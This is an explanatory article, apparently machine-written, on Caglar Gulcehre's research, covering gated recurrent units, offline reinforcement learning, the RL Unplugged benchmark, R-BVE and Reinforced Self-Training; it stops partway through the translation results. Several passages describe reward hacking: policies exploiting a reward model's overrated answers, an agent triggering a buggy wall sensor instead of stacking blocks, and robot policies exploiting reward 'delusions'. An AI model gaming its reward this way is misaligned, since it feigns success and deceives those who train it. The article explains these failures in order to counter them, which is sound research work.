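# Caglar Gulcehre on reinforcement learning from feedback and aligning language models

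## Who is Caglar Gulcehre, and what does a reader need to know first?

Caglar Gulcehre (born 1985) is a machine learning researcher who has worked on the design and training of neural networks and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. In 2014 he co-wrote one of the papers that brought neural networks into machine translation. He led the work at DeepMind in 2023 on Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a method for fitting language models to human preferences. On his academic site, he describes the aim as building "agents that can learn from a feedback signal" and adds that such signals are often weak, sparse and noisy, which is a fair description of human ratings of a chatbot's answers.

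Gulcehre worked at Tübitak, Turkey's scientific research council, until 2011, and then did a PhD at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, under the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. An older site by Gulcehre lists internships and part-time jobs from those years at DeepMind, IBM Research, Maluuba and Microsoft Research. His thesis, *Learning and time* (2018), is about memory and curricula (the order in which training examples are presented) for language understanding. He had been at DeepMind for about a year when he defended it, and he rose to staff research scientist there. He then moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The ETH Board's *24 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023) lists him among the tenure-track assistant professors appointed in March 2023. At EPFL he founded CLAIRE, the Caglar Gulcehre Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Research.

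He no longer holds that post, though the university's own pages don't make this clear. One version of the EPFL staff directory places him in CLAIRE and lists a doctoral course on training large language models. A 2026 version of his entry gives no lab affiliation but still names seven PhD students. The ETH Board's *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026) explains the difference. Gulcehre took a sabbatical after becoming Senior Principal Research Scientist at Microsoft's AI research lab in England, and the board announced in May 2026 that he would leave EPFL at the end of July to continue there.

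### Sequence models and the gated recurrent unit

Gulcehre's early papers deal with recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Training sends an error signal backwards through these steps, each of which multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps, so the network can barely learn that the first word of a long passage matters for the last.

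*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced a remedy that researchers now call the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Kyunghyun Cho led the paper and Gulcehre was the third of seven authors. Each hidden unit has two gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous state. The reset gate controls how much of the previous state enters a candidate for the new state. With the gate near 0, the candidate depends on the current word alone. The update gate $z$ then mixes the old value with the candidate $\tilde{h}$, in the form that *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) gives:

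$$h^{\langle t \rangle} = z\,h^{\langle t-1 \rangle} + (1 - z)\,\tilde{h}^{\langle t \rangle}$$

If $z$ stays at 0.99, about 37% of the original value remains after 100 steps. If it stays at 0.5, only about 0.1% remains after ten. The error signal is multiplied by the same factors as it travels backwards along the same path. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) attributes gated units' advantage over plain ones in learning long-range dependencies to paths through the network on which the product of these factors stays close to 1. Because each unit has its own gates, some units learn to track the last few words while others keep information for much longer.

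The GRU is a simpler relative of the long short-term memory (LSTM) unit of 1997. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compared the two on music and speech data. Both did better than plain recurrent units, and neither clearly beat the other. Gulcehre was also second author, after Razvan Pascanu, of *How to Construct Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). That paper added layers inside the step from one state to the next, whereas earlier designs had mostly stacked whole networks on top of each other.

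He led most of the sequence papers that followed. *Pointing the Unknown Words* (2016) dealt with the fixed vocabulary of translation and summarization models, which has no entry for a rare surname. Gulcehre and colleagues let the model point to a word in the source text and copy it, and trained the model to choose between copying and using its vocabulary. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) attached an external memory with learned addresses to a recurrent network. *Noisy Activation Functions* (2016) returned to a weakness of gates. A gate close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in its input, so almost no error signal passes through it. The paper added noise to gates in those ranges.

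Two more of the papers he led or co-led concern translation. *On Using Monolingual Corpora in Neural Machine Translation* (2015) addressed the scarcity of translated pairs by using text in a single language, which is plentiful. Gulcehre and colleagues trained a language model on this text and fed its hidden state into the translation model through a gate. They called this deep fusion, to distinguish it from shallow fusion, which only adds up the two models' scores for each candidate word. Gulcehre says a later paper on the same theme won a best research paper award at Interspeech 2022. In *Plan, Attend, Generate* (2017), which he co-led with Francis Dutil, the model plans which source words it will attend to over the next several steps, and a learned commitment signal determines whether it follows that plan or recomputes it.

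Gulcehre was the fourth of five authors on *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), which Ramesh Nallapati led. The team turned CNN and Daily Mail articles and their editor-written highlights into what became a standard benchmark for summarization.

### Saddle points and other obstacles to training

Training a network means searching for parameter values that make its error small. Dauphin, Pascanu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* that saddle points obstruct this search more often than poor local minima, which had long been a common worry. At a poor local minimum, every small move increases the error, although far better points exist elsewhere. The error surface is also flat at a saddle point, but it curves upwards in some directions and downwards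 in others.

A flat point is a local minimum only if the surface curves upwards in every independent direction. If a coin toss decided each direction's curvature, about one in a million flat points in 20 dimensions would be a minimum, and networks have at least thousands of dimensions. Real curvatures are not independent coin tosses, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on results from statistical physics about random surfaces. On those surfaces, flat points with high error nearly always have many downward directions, while minima cluster at low error. The researchers then looked for flat points in small networks trained on shrunken image datasets, and again found that the share of downward directions rose with the error. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the pattern holds for large models, because the networks were tiny by present standards and the theory concerns random surfaces.

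Saddle points can slow or trap an optimizer. On the surface $x^2 - y^2$, which has a saddle at the origin, plain gradient descent moves away along $y$, but very slowly if it starts near $y = 0$. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature, lands exactly on the saddle because the curvature along $y$ is negative and dividing by it reverses the direction of travel. The paper's fix was to divide by the absolute value of the curvature, which moves a point at $y$ to $2y$, farther from the saddle.

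Gulcehre was third author of that paper and led two related ones. In *Knowledge Matters* (2013), he and Bengio built a task in which a network sees an image with three small shapes and must tell whether all three are the same. Standard networks did no better than chance. When they first trained the lower part of a network to recognize the individual shapes, the network solved the task. So the same network could represent a good solution, but standard training failed to find it. *Mollifying Networks* (2016) takes a similar approach, starting with a smoothed, easier version of the training problem and gradually restoring the original.

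### Mixing recurrence with attention

Around 2017 the transformer replaced recurrent networks in language processing. Its central operation, attention, compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one. This gives it precise access to earlier tokens, but the work per token and the memory needed both grow with the length of the text. A recurrent network does a constant amount of work per token and keeps a state of fixed size, but it must compress all the earlier text into that state.

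*Griffin* (2024), which Soham De and Samuel Smith led and on which Gulcehre was last author, combines recurrence and attention in one model. Two of every three layers are recurrent, and the third uses local attention, which looks back only over a fixed window of recent tokens. The recurrent layers carry information from further back. They build on the linear recurrent unit, from a 2023 paper that Gulcehre also co-wrote, and like the GRU they have gates that set how much of the old state is kept. Unlike in the GRU, these gates depend only on the current input, and the old state does not pass through a nonlinear function to produce the new one. This makes the recurrence efficient to compute on modern chips.

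According to the abstract, which Mila reproduces on its page about Gulcehre, Griffin matched Meta's Llama-2 after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. It also handled sequences much longer than those in its training data and generated text with less delay than a transformer. De and colleagues scaled it to 14 billion parameters. Griffin and Llama-2 were trained on different data, however, so data quality could account for part of Griffin's advantage.

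Gulcehre worked on three other architecture papers while at DeepMind. He led *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018), which computes attention in a curved space. The volume of this space grows exponentially with distance, as the number of branches in a tree does, so it fits hierarchies well. He was one of 27 co-authors on *Relational Inductive Biases, Deep Learning, and Graph Networks* (2018), led by Peter Battaglia, which set out a common framework for networks that operate on objects and the relations between them. He also co-authored *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), led by Emilio Parisotto. Its model, GTrXL, uses GRU-style gates where an ordinary transformer adds a layer's output to its input. Transformers had been hard to train on reinforcement learning tasks, and the gates made them stable.

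At EPFL, the emphasis moved to efficiency. EPFL's publication list names Xiuying Wei first and Gulcehre last, the usual place for the head of a lab, on both papers relevant here. *Building on Efficient Foundations* (2024) replaced the large weight matrices in a transformer's feedforward layers with structured ones. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, but writing it as the product of two thin matrices of width 512 reduces that to about 4.2 million. Networks with this structure train poorly from scratch, so Wei and colleagues added a procedure they call self-guided training. They tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

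*RAT* (2025) cuts the text into chunks, runs a recurrence inside each chunk and applies attention across chunks. With chunks of 16 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens leaves about 6,250 items to attend to. In the abstract on Mila's page, Wei and colleagues report that RAT trains seven times as fast as standard attention at that length and generates nine times as fast at the 4,000-token position, with similar accuracy. These speedups are for the RAT layer alone, so a whole model gains less.

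### From human judgements to a trained model

Gulcehre's work on aligning language models starts from a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over actions in a given situation, and a reward is a number received after an action. Training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward. A language model is already a policy, where the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. In the formulas below, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

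The recipe begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to a range of prompts. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. But imitation is limited because the examples give the model no information about which of two decent answers is better.

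Comparisons supply that information. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt and people choose the one they prefer, which is easier than writing a good answer or giving it a mark out of ten. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r(x, y)$ that accounts for those choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

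$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one answer scores 3 and the other 2, the gap is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the best-fitting gap is very close to 1.

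The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 103 and 102 would predict the same choices as any other pair one point apart, so a reward has no natural zero, and scores for different prompts need not be comparable. The formula also assumes that a single number can rank all answers to a prompt. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, it must predict that they prefer A to C by a wider margin than either.

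Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Left alone, this goes wrong in a predictable way. The reward model has seen only a certain range of answers, and outside that range its scores are guesswork. A policy under pressure to score well drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates, such as needless length, and the measured reward rises while the answers get no better. Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual protection is a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model from the start of the process:

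$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalty, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over those same answers. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the penalty subtracts. If an answer has become eight times as probable as it was under the reference model, the difference in logs is about 2.1, so $\beta = 0.1$ takes 0.21 off its reward.

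This problem has an exact solution in theory. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model and with a reward gap of 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a mild human preference into near-certainty, which does harm if the reward model was wrong about the gap. For real text, the rescaling can't be computed directly because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Practical methods approximate the solution by sampling, and quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), a 2025 method from Gulcehre's lab, is an attempt to avoid the sum.

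Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI made the whole sequence standard with *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Their raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### Online and offline learning

Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an online algorithm. In online learning, the model trains on fresh samples from its current policy. It writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, the policy is updated slightly, and the old answers are discarded. The policy therefore gets feedback on its current mistakes, including new ones. This takes considerable computation, because generating text is slow and the loop repeats it throughout training.

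Gulcehre and colleagues define offline learning, also called batch learning, as learning from logged data alone, with no access to an environment. For a language model, this fixed log might hold prompts, answers and scores collected months earlier. Training can go over the same records many times, and no untested policy acts on anyone during training. The weakness of this approach is that the log doesn't include the results of actions that weren't taken. If training leads the policy to overrate an action that rarely appears in the log, nothing in the data corrects the error, and the usual methods for estimating long-term reward can amplify it. Gulcehre worked on this problem at DeepMind for several years, mostly on video games and simulated control tasks, before he applied the same ideas to language.

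## What did Gulcehre's research find about learning from recorded data?

Much of Gulcehre's work at DeepMind deals with offline RL's tendency to overestimate the value of some actions, which makes it unreliable. To address this, he and his colleagues developed a method that estimates how well the recorded behaviour performs and improves on it once, whereas standard methods keep trying to improve on it throughout training.

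### The problem of overrated actions

Many RL methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. A log of past behaviour consists of transitions, each with a state, the action taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Q-learning goes through the transitions and reduces this squared error:

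$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Q-learning}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

In words, the value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimated value. $\bar{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target from changing at every update. The network therefore learns partly from its own estimates, which researchers call bootstrapping.

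The maximum is the weak point because it favors actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose the next state offers three actions, A, B and C, with true values of 5, 4 and 1. The log contains plenty of A and B, so their estimates are about right. It contains no examples of C, and the network estimates its value at 9. The maximum is then 9 instead of 5. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the previous action is 8.1 when it should be 4.5. The target for the action before that is 7.29 instead of 4.05, and the error continues backwards through the log. A policy trained this way will choose C and earn 1, when it could have earned 5 by choosing A.

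Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* why the same error does much less harm online. An agent that overrates C soon tries it, receives a reward of 1 and lowers its estimate. The overestimate also leads the agent to explore.

The estimates can grow without limit. Gulcehre and colleagues prove this with a tiny network and three recorded transitions. The network uses one weight for two neighbouring states, so the second state's estimate is always, say, 1.2 times the first's. The log has no transition out of the second state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning pulls the first estimate towards 1.08 times its current value, which raises the second estimate as well. After 100 full updates the first estimate is about 2,200 times its starting value, although the recorded move between the two states earned nothing. The log contains every step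 of the best path, so good data on the right behaviour is not enough to prevent divergence. The proof shows that divergence can happen, but not how often it does.

### Demonstrations and learned rewards

One way to use recorded data is to add a few good demonstrations to an agent's online training. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues did this for tasks with very rare rewards. They built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, where the agent sees only what is in front of it and the layout changes every episode. In the Baseball task, the agent must find a bat, knock a ball off a plinth, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to collect an apple, which gives the only reward.

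Their agent, R2D3, keeps its own experience in one memory and 100 human demonstrations per task in another. A training batch has 32 sequences, and each comes from the demonstrations with a fixed probability, the demo ratio. On four of the six tasks that R2D3 learned, the best ratio was 1/256, or about one demonstration sequence in every eight batches. At such a low ratio, the demonstrations mainly steered exploration. Early in training on Baseball, R2D3 agents were picking up the bat, while agents trained without demonstrations rarely touched it.

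R2D3 matched or beat the human demonstrators on four tasks. Behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations, the same agent without demonstrations, and an earlier demonstration-based agent without memory all failed to learn any of the eight. Saying that R2D3 learned six is a little generous, since only one of five training runs succeeded on one of them. That task was to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a wall sensor. The agent instead pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way that, because of a bug, left it switched on, which none of the demonstrators had done. This was a small case of reward hacking, and the agent learned to stack once the team had fixed the bug.

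R2D3 still needed at least ten billion steps of fresh experience per task, more than a physical robot could collect. Other researchers at DeepMind, several of them regular co-authors of Gulcehre's, therefore trained robot arms offline. Gulcehre was not on that team, but its method is close to RLHF. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), people watched a video of a robot and drew a curve between 0 and 1 to show its progress towards a goal. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute.

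The annotators agreed on which moments in a video were better but not on the overall scale, so the team trained the reward model mostly on rankings. If an annotator sketched the reward for one frame more than 0.2 above that for another in the same video, the model was trained to score it at least 0.1 higher. The team also trained the model to separate successful frames from unsuccessful ones. For the task of stacking a green block on a red one, people sketched rewards for 1,201 episodes. The team then used the reward model to score the whole collection of about 37,900 episodes, including some recorded for other purposes, and trained a policy offline on these scored episodes.

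On the real arm, the policies lifted a familiar block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%. With green objects absent from the training data, the rates were 50% and 40%. Each condition had only ten starting layouts, so small differences between methods mean little. But when Cabi and colleagues trained only on episodes recorded for the target task, success fell to zero in nearly every condition. This fits the account of overrated actions, because records of irrelevant or clumsy movements help show what those movements are worth.

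RLHF follows the same sequence of human judgements, reward model and policy, and relies on comparisons for much the same reason. It also has similar failures. Cabi and colleagues' early policies exploited what the team called "delusions", where the reward model gave high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted. Instead of using a KL penalty, as RLHF would, the team had people sketch rewards for those episodes, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy, typically for two or three rounds. This alternation between collecting data with the current policy and training offline is called growing batch RL, and ReST later applied it to language models.

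Gulcehre did co-write a paper on a related method that needs no sketches. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model to distinguish a small set of demonstrations from a large set of unlabelled recordings. They adjusted the training loss because some unlabelled episodes are successes, and treating them all as failures would penalize good behaviour. They then used critic-regularized regression, a method from another paper Gulcehre co-wrote. In its basic form, this method trains the policy to imitate a recorded action only if the value function rates that action above the policy's own choice.

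On four simulated arm tasks, this method earned 20% to 100% more reward than behaviour cloning. The filter also protected it from some of the bad data. When the team doubled a walking task's dataset by adding poor episodes, behaviour cloning's score fell from 396 to 248, while the new method's stayed at about 830. On two of the four tasks in that test, the new method's score fell by 13% and 27%, though it still beat behaviour cloning.

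### A shared benchmark

Gulcehre led RL Unplugged (2020), a benchmark that provides common data and rules for comparing such methods. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the benchmark's four sources: Atari games, the DeepMind Control Suite of simulated bodies and machines, DeepMind's locomotion tasks, and a suite that imitates real-world difficulties such as an environment that changes over time. The datasets vary a lot in size. Among those for the control tasks that Żołna and colleagues used, the one for balancing a pole on a cart has 40 episodes and the one for a running humanoid has 3,000. Gulcehre's team later added small diagnostic tasks and first-person 3D tasks to the benchmark.

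RL Unplugged's evaluation rule limits how researchers choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate. Researchers often chose them by training many versions, running each one in the game and keeping the best, which reintroduces the interaction that offline learning is meant to avoid. The rule allows this kind of tuning on only some tasks. On the others, researchers must fix the settings without running any policy, and they can use the environment only for the final score. For Atari, nine games are for tuning and 37 are for the stricter test.

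The main criticism was that the recordings came from agents trained online. *D4RL* (2020), a rival benchmark, raised this objection, and the 2022 survey repeats it. An agent in training tries a wide range of actions, good and bad, whereas a log of people at work may cover far fewer. The NeurIPS meta-review of *RL Unplugged* (2020) also mentions a reviewer who opposed acceptance because the tasks were too far from industrial use. These objections are fair, and they apply to the Atari results below. Even so, the benchmark has remained a reference point, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it.

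### Improving on the data once

Regularized behaviour value estimation (R-BVE), the method of the 2021 paper, begins by removing the maximum from the Q-learning update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BVE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a'$ is the next action in the log. If the log in the earlier example contains A and B equally often, the target averages 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. That is lower than the ideal 4.5 but much closer to it than 8.1, and the target doesn't use the guess about C. The network learns the value of the policy that produced the data. The agent starts choosing the highest-valued action in each state only at deployment, which is the single step of improvement on that policy.

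Gulcehre and colleagues prove that one step of improvement gives the best possible policy under certain conditions. Moves must have predictable results, every episode must end, the only reward must come at the end and be either high or low, and the recorded policy must have some chance of the high reward wherever that reward is reachable. The values must also be exact, which a neural network can't guarantee. Under these conditions, even a poor policy's values distinguish moves that keep success possible from moves that rule it out. The team also gives a small grid world in which one step is not quite enough. A random policy has a value of −9.5 from the start, one step of improvement raises this to 42.16, and the optimum is 42.36.

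This leaves a problem at deployment. The agent now takes a maximum over all three actions, and nothing in training has lowered the 9 for C. R-BVE therefore adds a ranking regularizer, a penalty for any action $a_i$ whose value is not below that of the recorded action $a_t$ by a margin $\nu$:

$$C = w(s) \sum_{i \neq t} \max\left(Q(s,a_i) - Q(s,a_t) + \nu,\; 0\right)^2$$

On Atari the margin was 0.05. If the recorded action is A, the penalty for C is (9 − 5 + 0.05)², or about 16.4, and there is none for B. Training then pushes C down and A up. But if the recorded action is B, the penalty also pushes A down, even though A is the better action. Without a weight, the regularizer would favour whatever the recorded policy did most often. The weight $w(s)$ counters this by growing exponentially with the reward that followed in the log. The weight is about 2.7 for a state whose return is half a point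 above average, and about 0.37 for a state whose return is half a point below.

Gulcehre and colleagues compared R-BVE with the leading methods of the time on the 37 Atari games in the stricter test. The scores are medians on a scale that makes games comparable.

| Method | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates all the data | 50.8 |
| Double DQN | Q-learning with a correction for noise in the maximum | 83.1 |
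| CQL | Lowers the values of unseen actions | 98.9 |
| BCQ | Considers only actions likely under the recorded policy | 102.6 |
| REM | Trains on random mixtures of several value estimates | 104.7 |
| IQN | Estimates the whole distribution of future reward | 104.8 |
| R-DQN | Q-learning plus the ranking regularizer | 108.2 |
| R-BVE | Behaviour values plus the ranking regularizer | 109.1 |

R-BVE scored highest on this test, but most of the improvement came from the regularizer. Adding it to Q-learning brought the score to 108.2, and then replacing Q-learning with behaviour values added less than a point. On the nine tuning games, behaviour values without the regularizer did about as well as double DQN.

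Limiting policy improvement to a single step mattered more when data was scarce. On small subsets of the Atari recordings, Q-learning severely overestimated the value of actions, with or without the regularizer, and scored well below the behaviour-value methods. The single step also mattered in 3D worlds, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and even 300 million transitions leave gaps in the data. In a maze task, offline Q-learning scored 2.7, behaviour values alone 9.9 and R-BVE 14.1.

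Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, was still the better choice for some data. On recordings of a well-trained agent in another 3D task, cloning scored 28.0 and R-BVE scored 17.1. When a quarter of the recorded actions were random, cloning scored 17.5 and R-BVE scored 25.6. The standard errors were between seven and ten points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The pattern makes sense, however, because a value function needs some bad moves for comparison, while cloning copies them.

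### Can a network's features predict its performance?

A team that can't run its policies needs another way to pick a good one. Aviral Kumar and colleagues had drawn attention in 2020 to a quantity that anyone can compute from the network alone. The last hidden layer turns each state into a list of numbers, its features, and the effective rank measures how many independent directions these features really use:

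$$\text{effective rank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j} \geq 0.99\right\}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the feature matrix, in descending order, and each measures the strength of one direction. If four features have singular values of 70, 29.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2. Kumar and colleagues had found that the rank often collapses during offline Q-learning, and that in many Atari games performance declines with it. The collapse might have caused the decline, but the correlation alone didn't establish that.

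In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on Atari, small diagnostic tasks and a 3D task. In a narrow set of runs, with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, a higher rank was associated with better play. When they widened the Atari experiments to 12 learning rates and 128 variations in settings such as dataset size and activation function, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some changes raised the rank without improving performance. Behaviour cloning agents had a higher rank than Q-learning agents but coped worse with random disturbances.

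The study also describes three phases of training. The network first learns simple behaviours, and its rank drops sharply. It then learns the more complex behaviours that earn high rewards. In some runs, a third phase follows in which the network loses capacity and performance falls. Effective rank can help identify these phases if everything else stays fixed, but it is a poor basis for choosing between different models. Gulcehre's EPFL lab later returned to feature collapse, this time in PPO.

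### StarCraft and very large action spaces

An Atari player has at most 18 actions. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player selects units, a command and a target, which gives roughly 10²⁶ actions at each step. Almost none of these appear in any log for a given situation, yet Q-learning takes the highest estimated value among all of them. If the errors in the estimates were independent and typically about one point, the largest overestimate among ten actions would average about 1.5 points, and among a million, nearly 5. A network's errors aren't independent, but more untested actions still mean more chances of a serious overestimate.

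Gulcehre co-authored *StarCraft II Unplugged*, a 2021 workshop paper led by Michaël Mathieu that turned the game into an offline benchmark. Gulcehre and colleagues summarize its result as showing that methods with a single step of improvement work well when the action space is very large and the data covers little of it. Q-learning is most likely to fail under these conditions. It also failed when Gulcehre's team later tried it on machine translation, where every word in the vocabulary is a possible action.

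The expanded version, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), also addresses the complaint about synthetic data by using a log of over a million games, mostly between amateur human players. The best offline agents won more than 90% of their games against an earlier DeepMind agent trained by behaviour cloning, so they had learned to do more than imitate. They still fell short of agents trained online.

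## How does Reinforced Self-Training work, and what did it achieve?

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) fine-tunes a language model on the best of its own answers, as scored by a reward model. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested it on machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. ReST's translations had reward scores well above those from supervised training or PPO, and human raters preferred them to the supervised model's. But the versions with the highest reward scores were not the ones raters liked best.

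### Between online and offline training

Gulcehre and colleagues argue that the compute needed to generate and score new text throughout training limits online methods such as PPO as the policy and reward model grow. Offline training avoids this computation, but the quality of the policy then depends on the fixed dataset.

ReST is a growing batch method, a compromise between online and offline reinforcement learning. It trains on each dataset several times before generating another, so it samples less often. The original data doesn't limit the policy's quality, because each new batch comes from an improved policy. Researchers can also read the samples and their scores before training on them, so they may spot reward hacking early.

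### The algorithm

ReST starts from a policy trained by behaviour cloning, for example on German sentences and their English translations. In the Grow step, this policy writes many translations of each German sentence, with enough randomness that they vary in quality. The dataset $\mathcal{D}_g$ combines these with the human translations, and the reward model gives every translation a score $R(x,y)$ between 0 and 1.

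The Improve step discards every translation that doesn't score above a threshold $\tau$ and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. Training reduces this loss:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\left[F(x,y;\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\right], \qquad F(x,y;\tau) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R(x,y) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ can be any offline loss. Gulcehre and colleagues mostly used the behaviour cloning loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. With this loss, all the translations that pass the filter get equal weight and the rest get none.

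The next Improve step filters the same dataset with a higher threshold. It continues training the policy from the previous step, at a lower learning rate because less data remains and language models quickly overfit small datasets. After the last Improve step, the policy can generate a new dataset and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the policy has written four translations of "Ich habe den Film schon gesehen", and the thresholds are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9:

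| Candidate | Score | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have already seen the film | 0.93 | kept | kept | kept |
| I have seen the film already | 0.84 | kept | kept | dropped |
| I saw the film | 0.74 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| I have the film beautifully seen | 0.21 | dropped | dropped | dropped |

If the policy was equally likely to write any of the four translations, its average score was 0.68. If it learns to imitate the remaining translations perfectly, the average rises to about 0.84 after the first Improve step, 0.89 after the second and 0.93 after the third. This works reliably only if the first threshold is above the current average. Every remaining translation then scores above that average, so a policy that imitates them does too, at least as measured by the reward model.

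In *Human-AI Alignment*, an EPFL lecture, Gulcehre tells students that an imitator can't do better than its teacher. ReST gets around this limit because the policy imitates a filtered version of itself. A drawback of the filter is that the loss contains no penalty for the fourth translation, which becomes less likely only because the others become more likely.

A single threshold can also leave a hard sentence with no training examples, if none of its candidates pass. The team tried a separate threshold for each sentence, for example by keeping only its top 10% of candidates, and got similar results.

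### Results on translation

Gulcehre and colleagues chose translation because it already had well-tested reward models, and they used three datasets. IWSLT 2014 (German to English) is the smallest, with about 160,000 source sentences and 100 candidates for each. WMT 2020 (Chinese to English) is far larger, so the team generated only 25 candidates per sentence, which still came to 890 million examples. The third was an internal Google dataset of web text (English to Chinese), for which the team ran ReST only on a small fine-tuning set, with 1,000 candidates per sentence.

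The policies were small translation models. Judging by their dimensions, they had between tens of millions and a few hundred million parameters, and they wrote at most 128 tokens at a time. The reward model was probably much larger. In their lecture slides, *Alignment and RL for LLMs*, Gulcehre and Cevher describe training reward models of 1 to 32 billion parameters for the project and finding that larger ones did better. Training a small translation policy against a large, well-tested reward model is a more favourable setting than RLHF for chat models, where the reward model has to judge much more varied answers.

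Each added Improve step raised the average reward on all three datasets. The team compared ReST with PPO on IWSLT 2014, with rewards on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
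| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

In the second row, the policy trains on all its samples without a filter and gains only one point, so the filter accounts for most of the improvement to 77.8. A second Grow step added another 5.3 points here, but only 0.8 on the web dataset.

The version of ReST that scored 77.8 is the best comparison with PPO, because it used fewer samples and still scored 6.2 points higher. The version that reached 83.1 used a third more samples than PPO. These counts support the claim that ReST makes better use of samples, but they don't measure total computation, because the table omits the computation for the 500,000 training updates in each Improve step.

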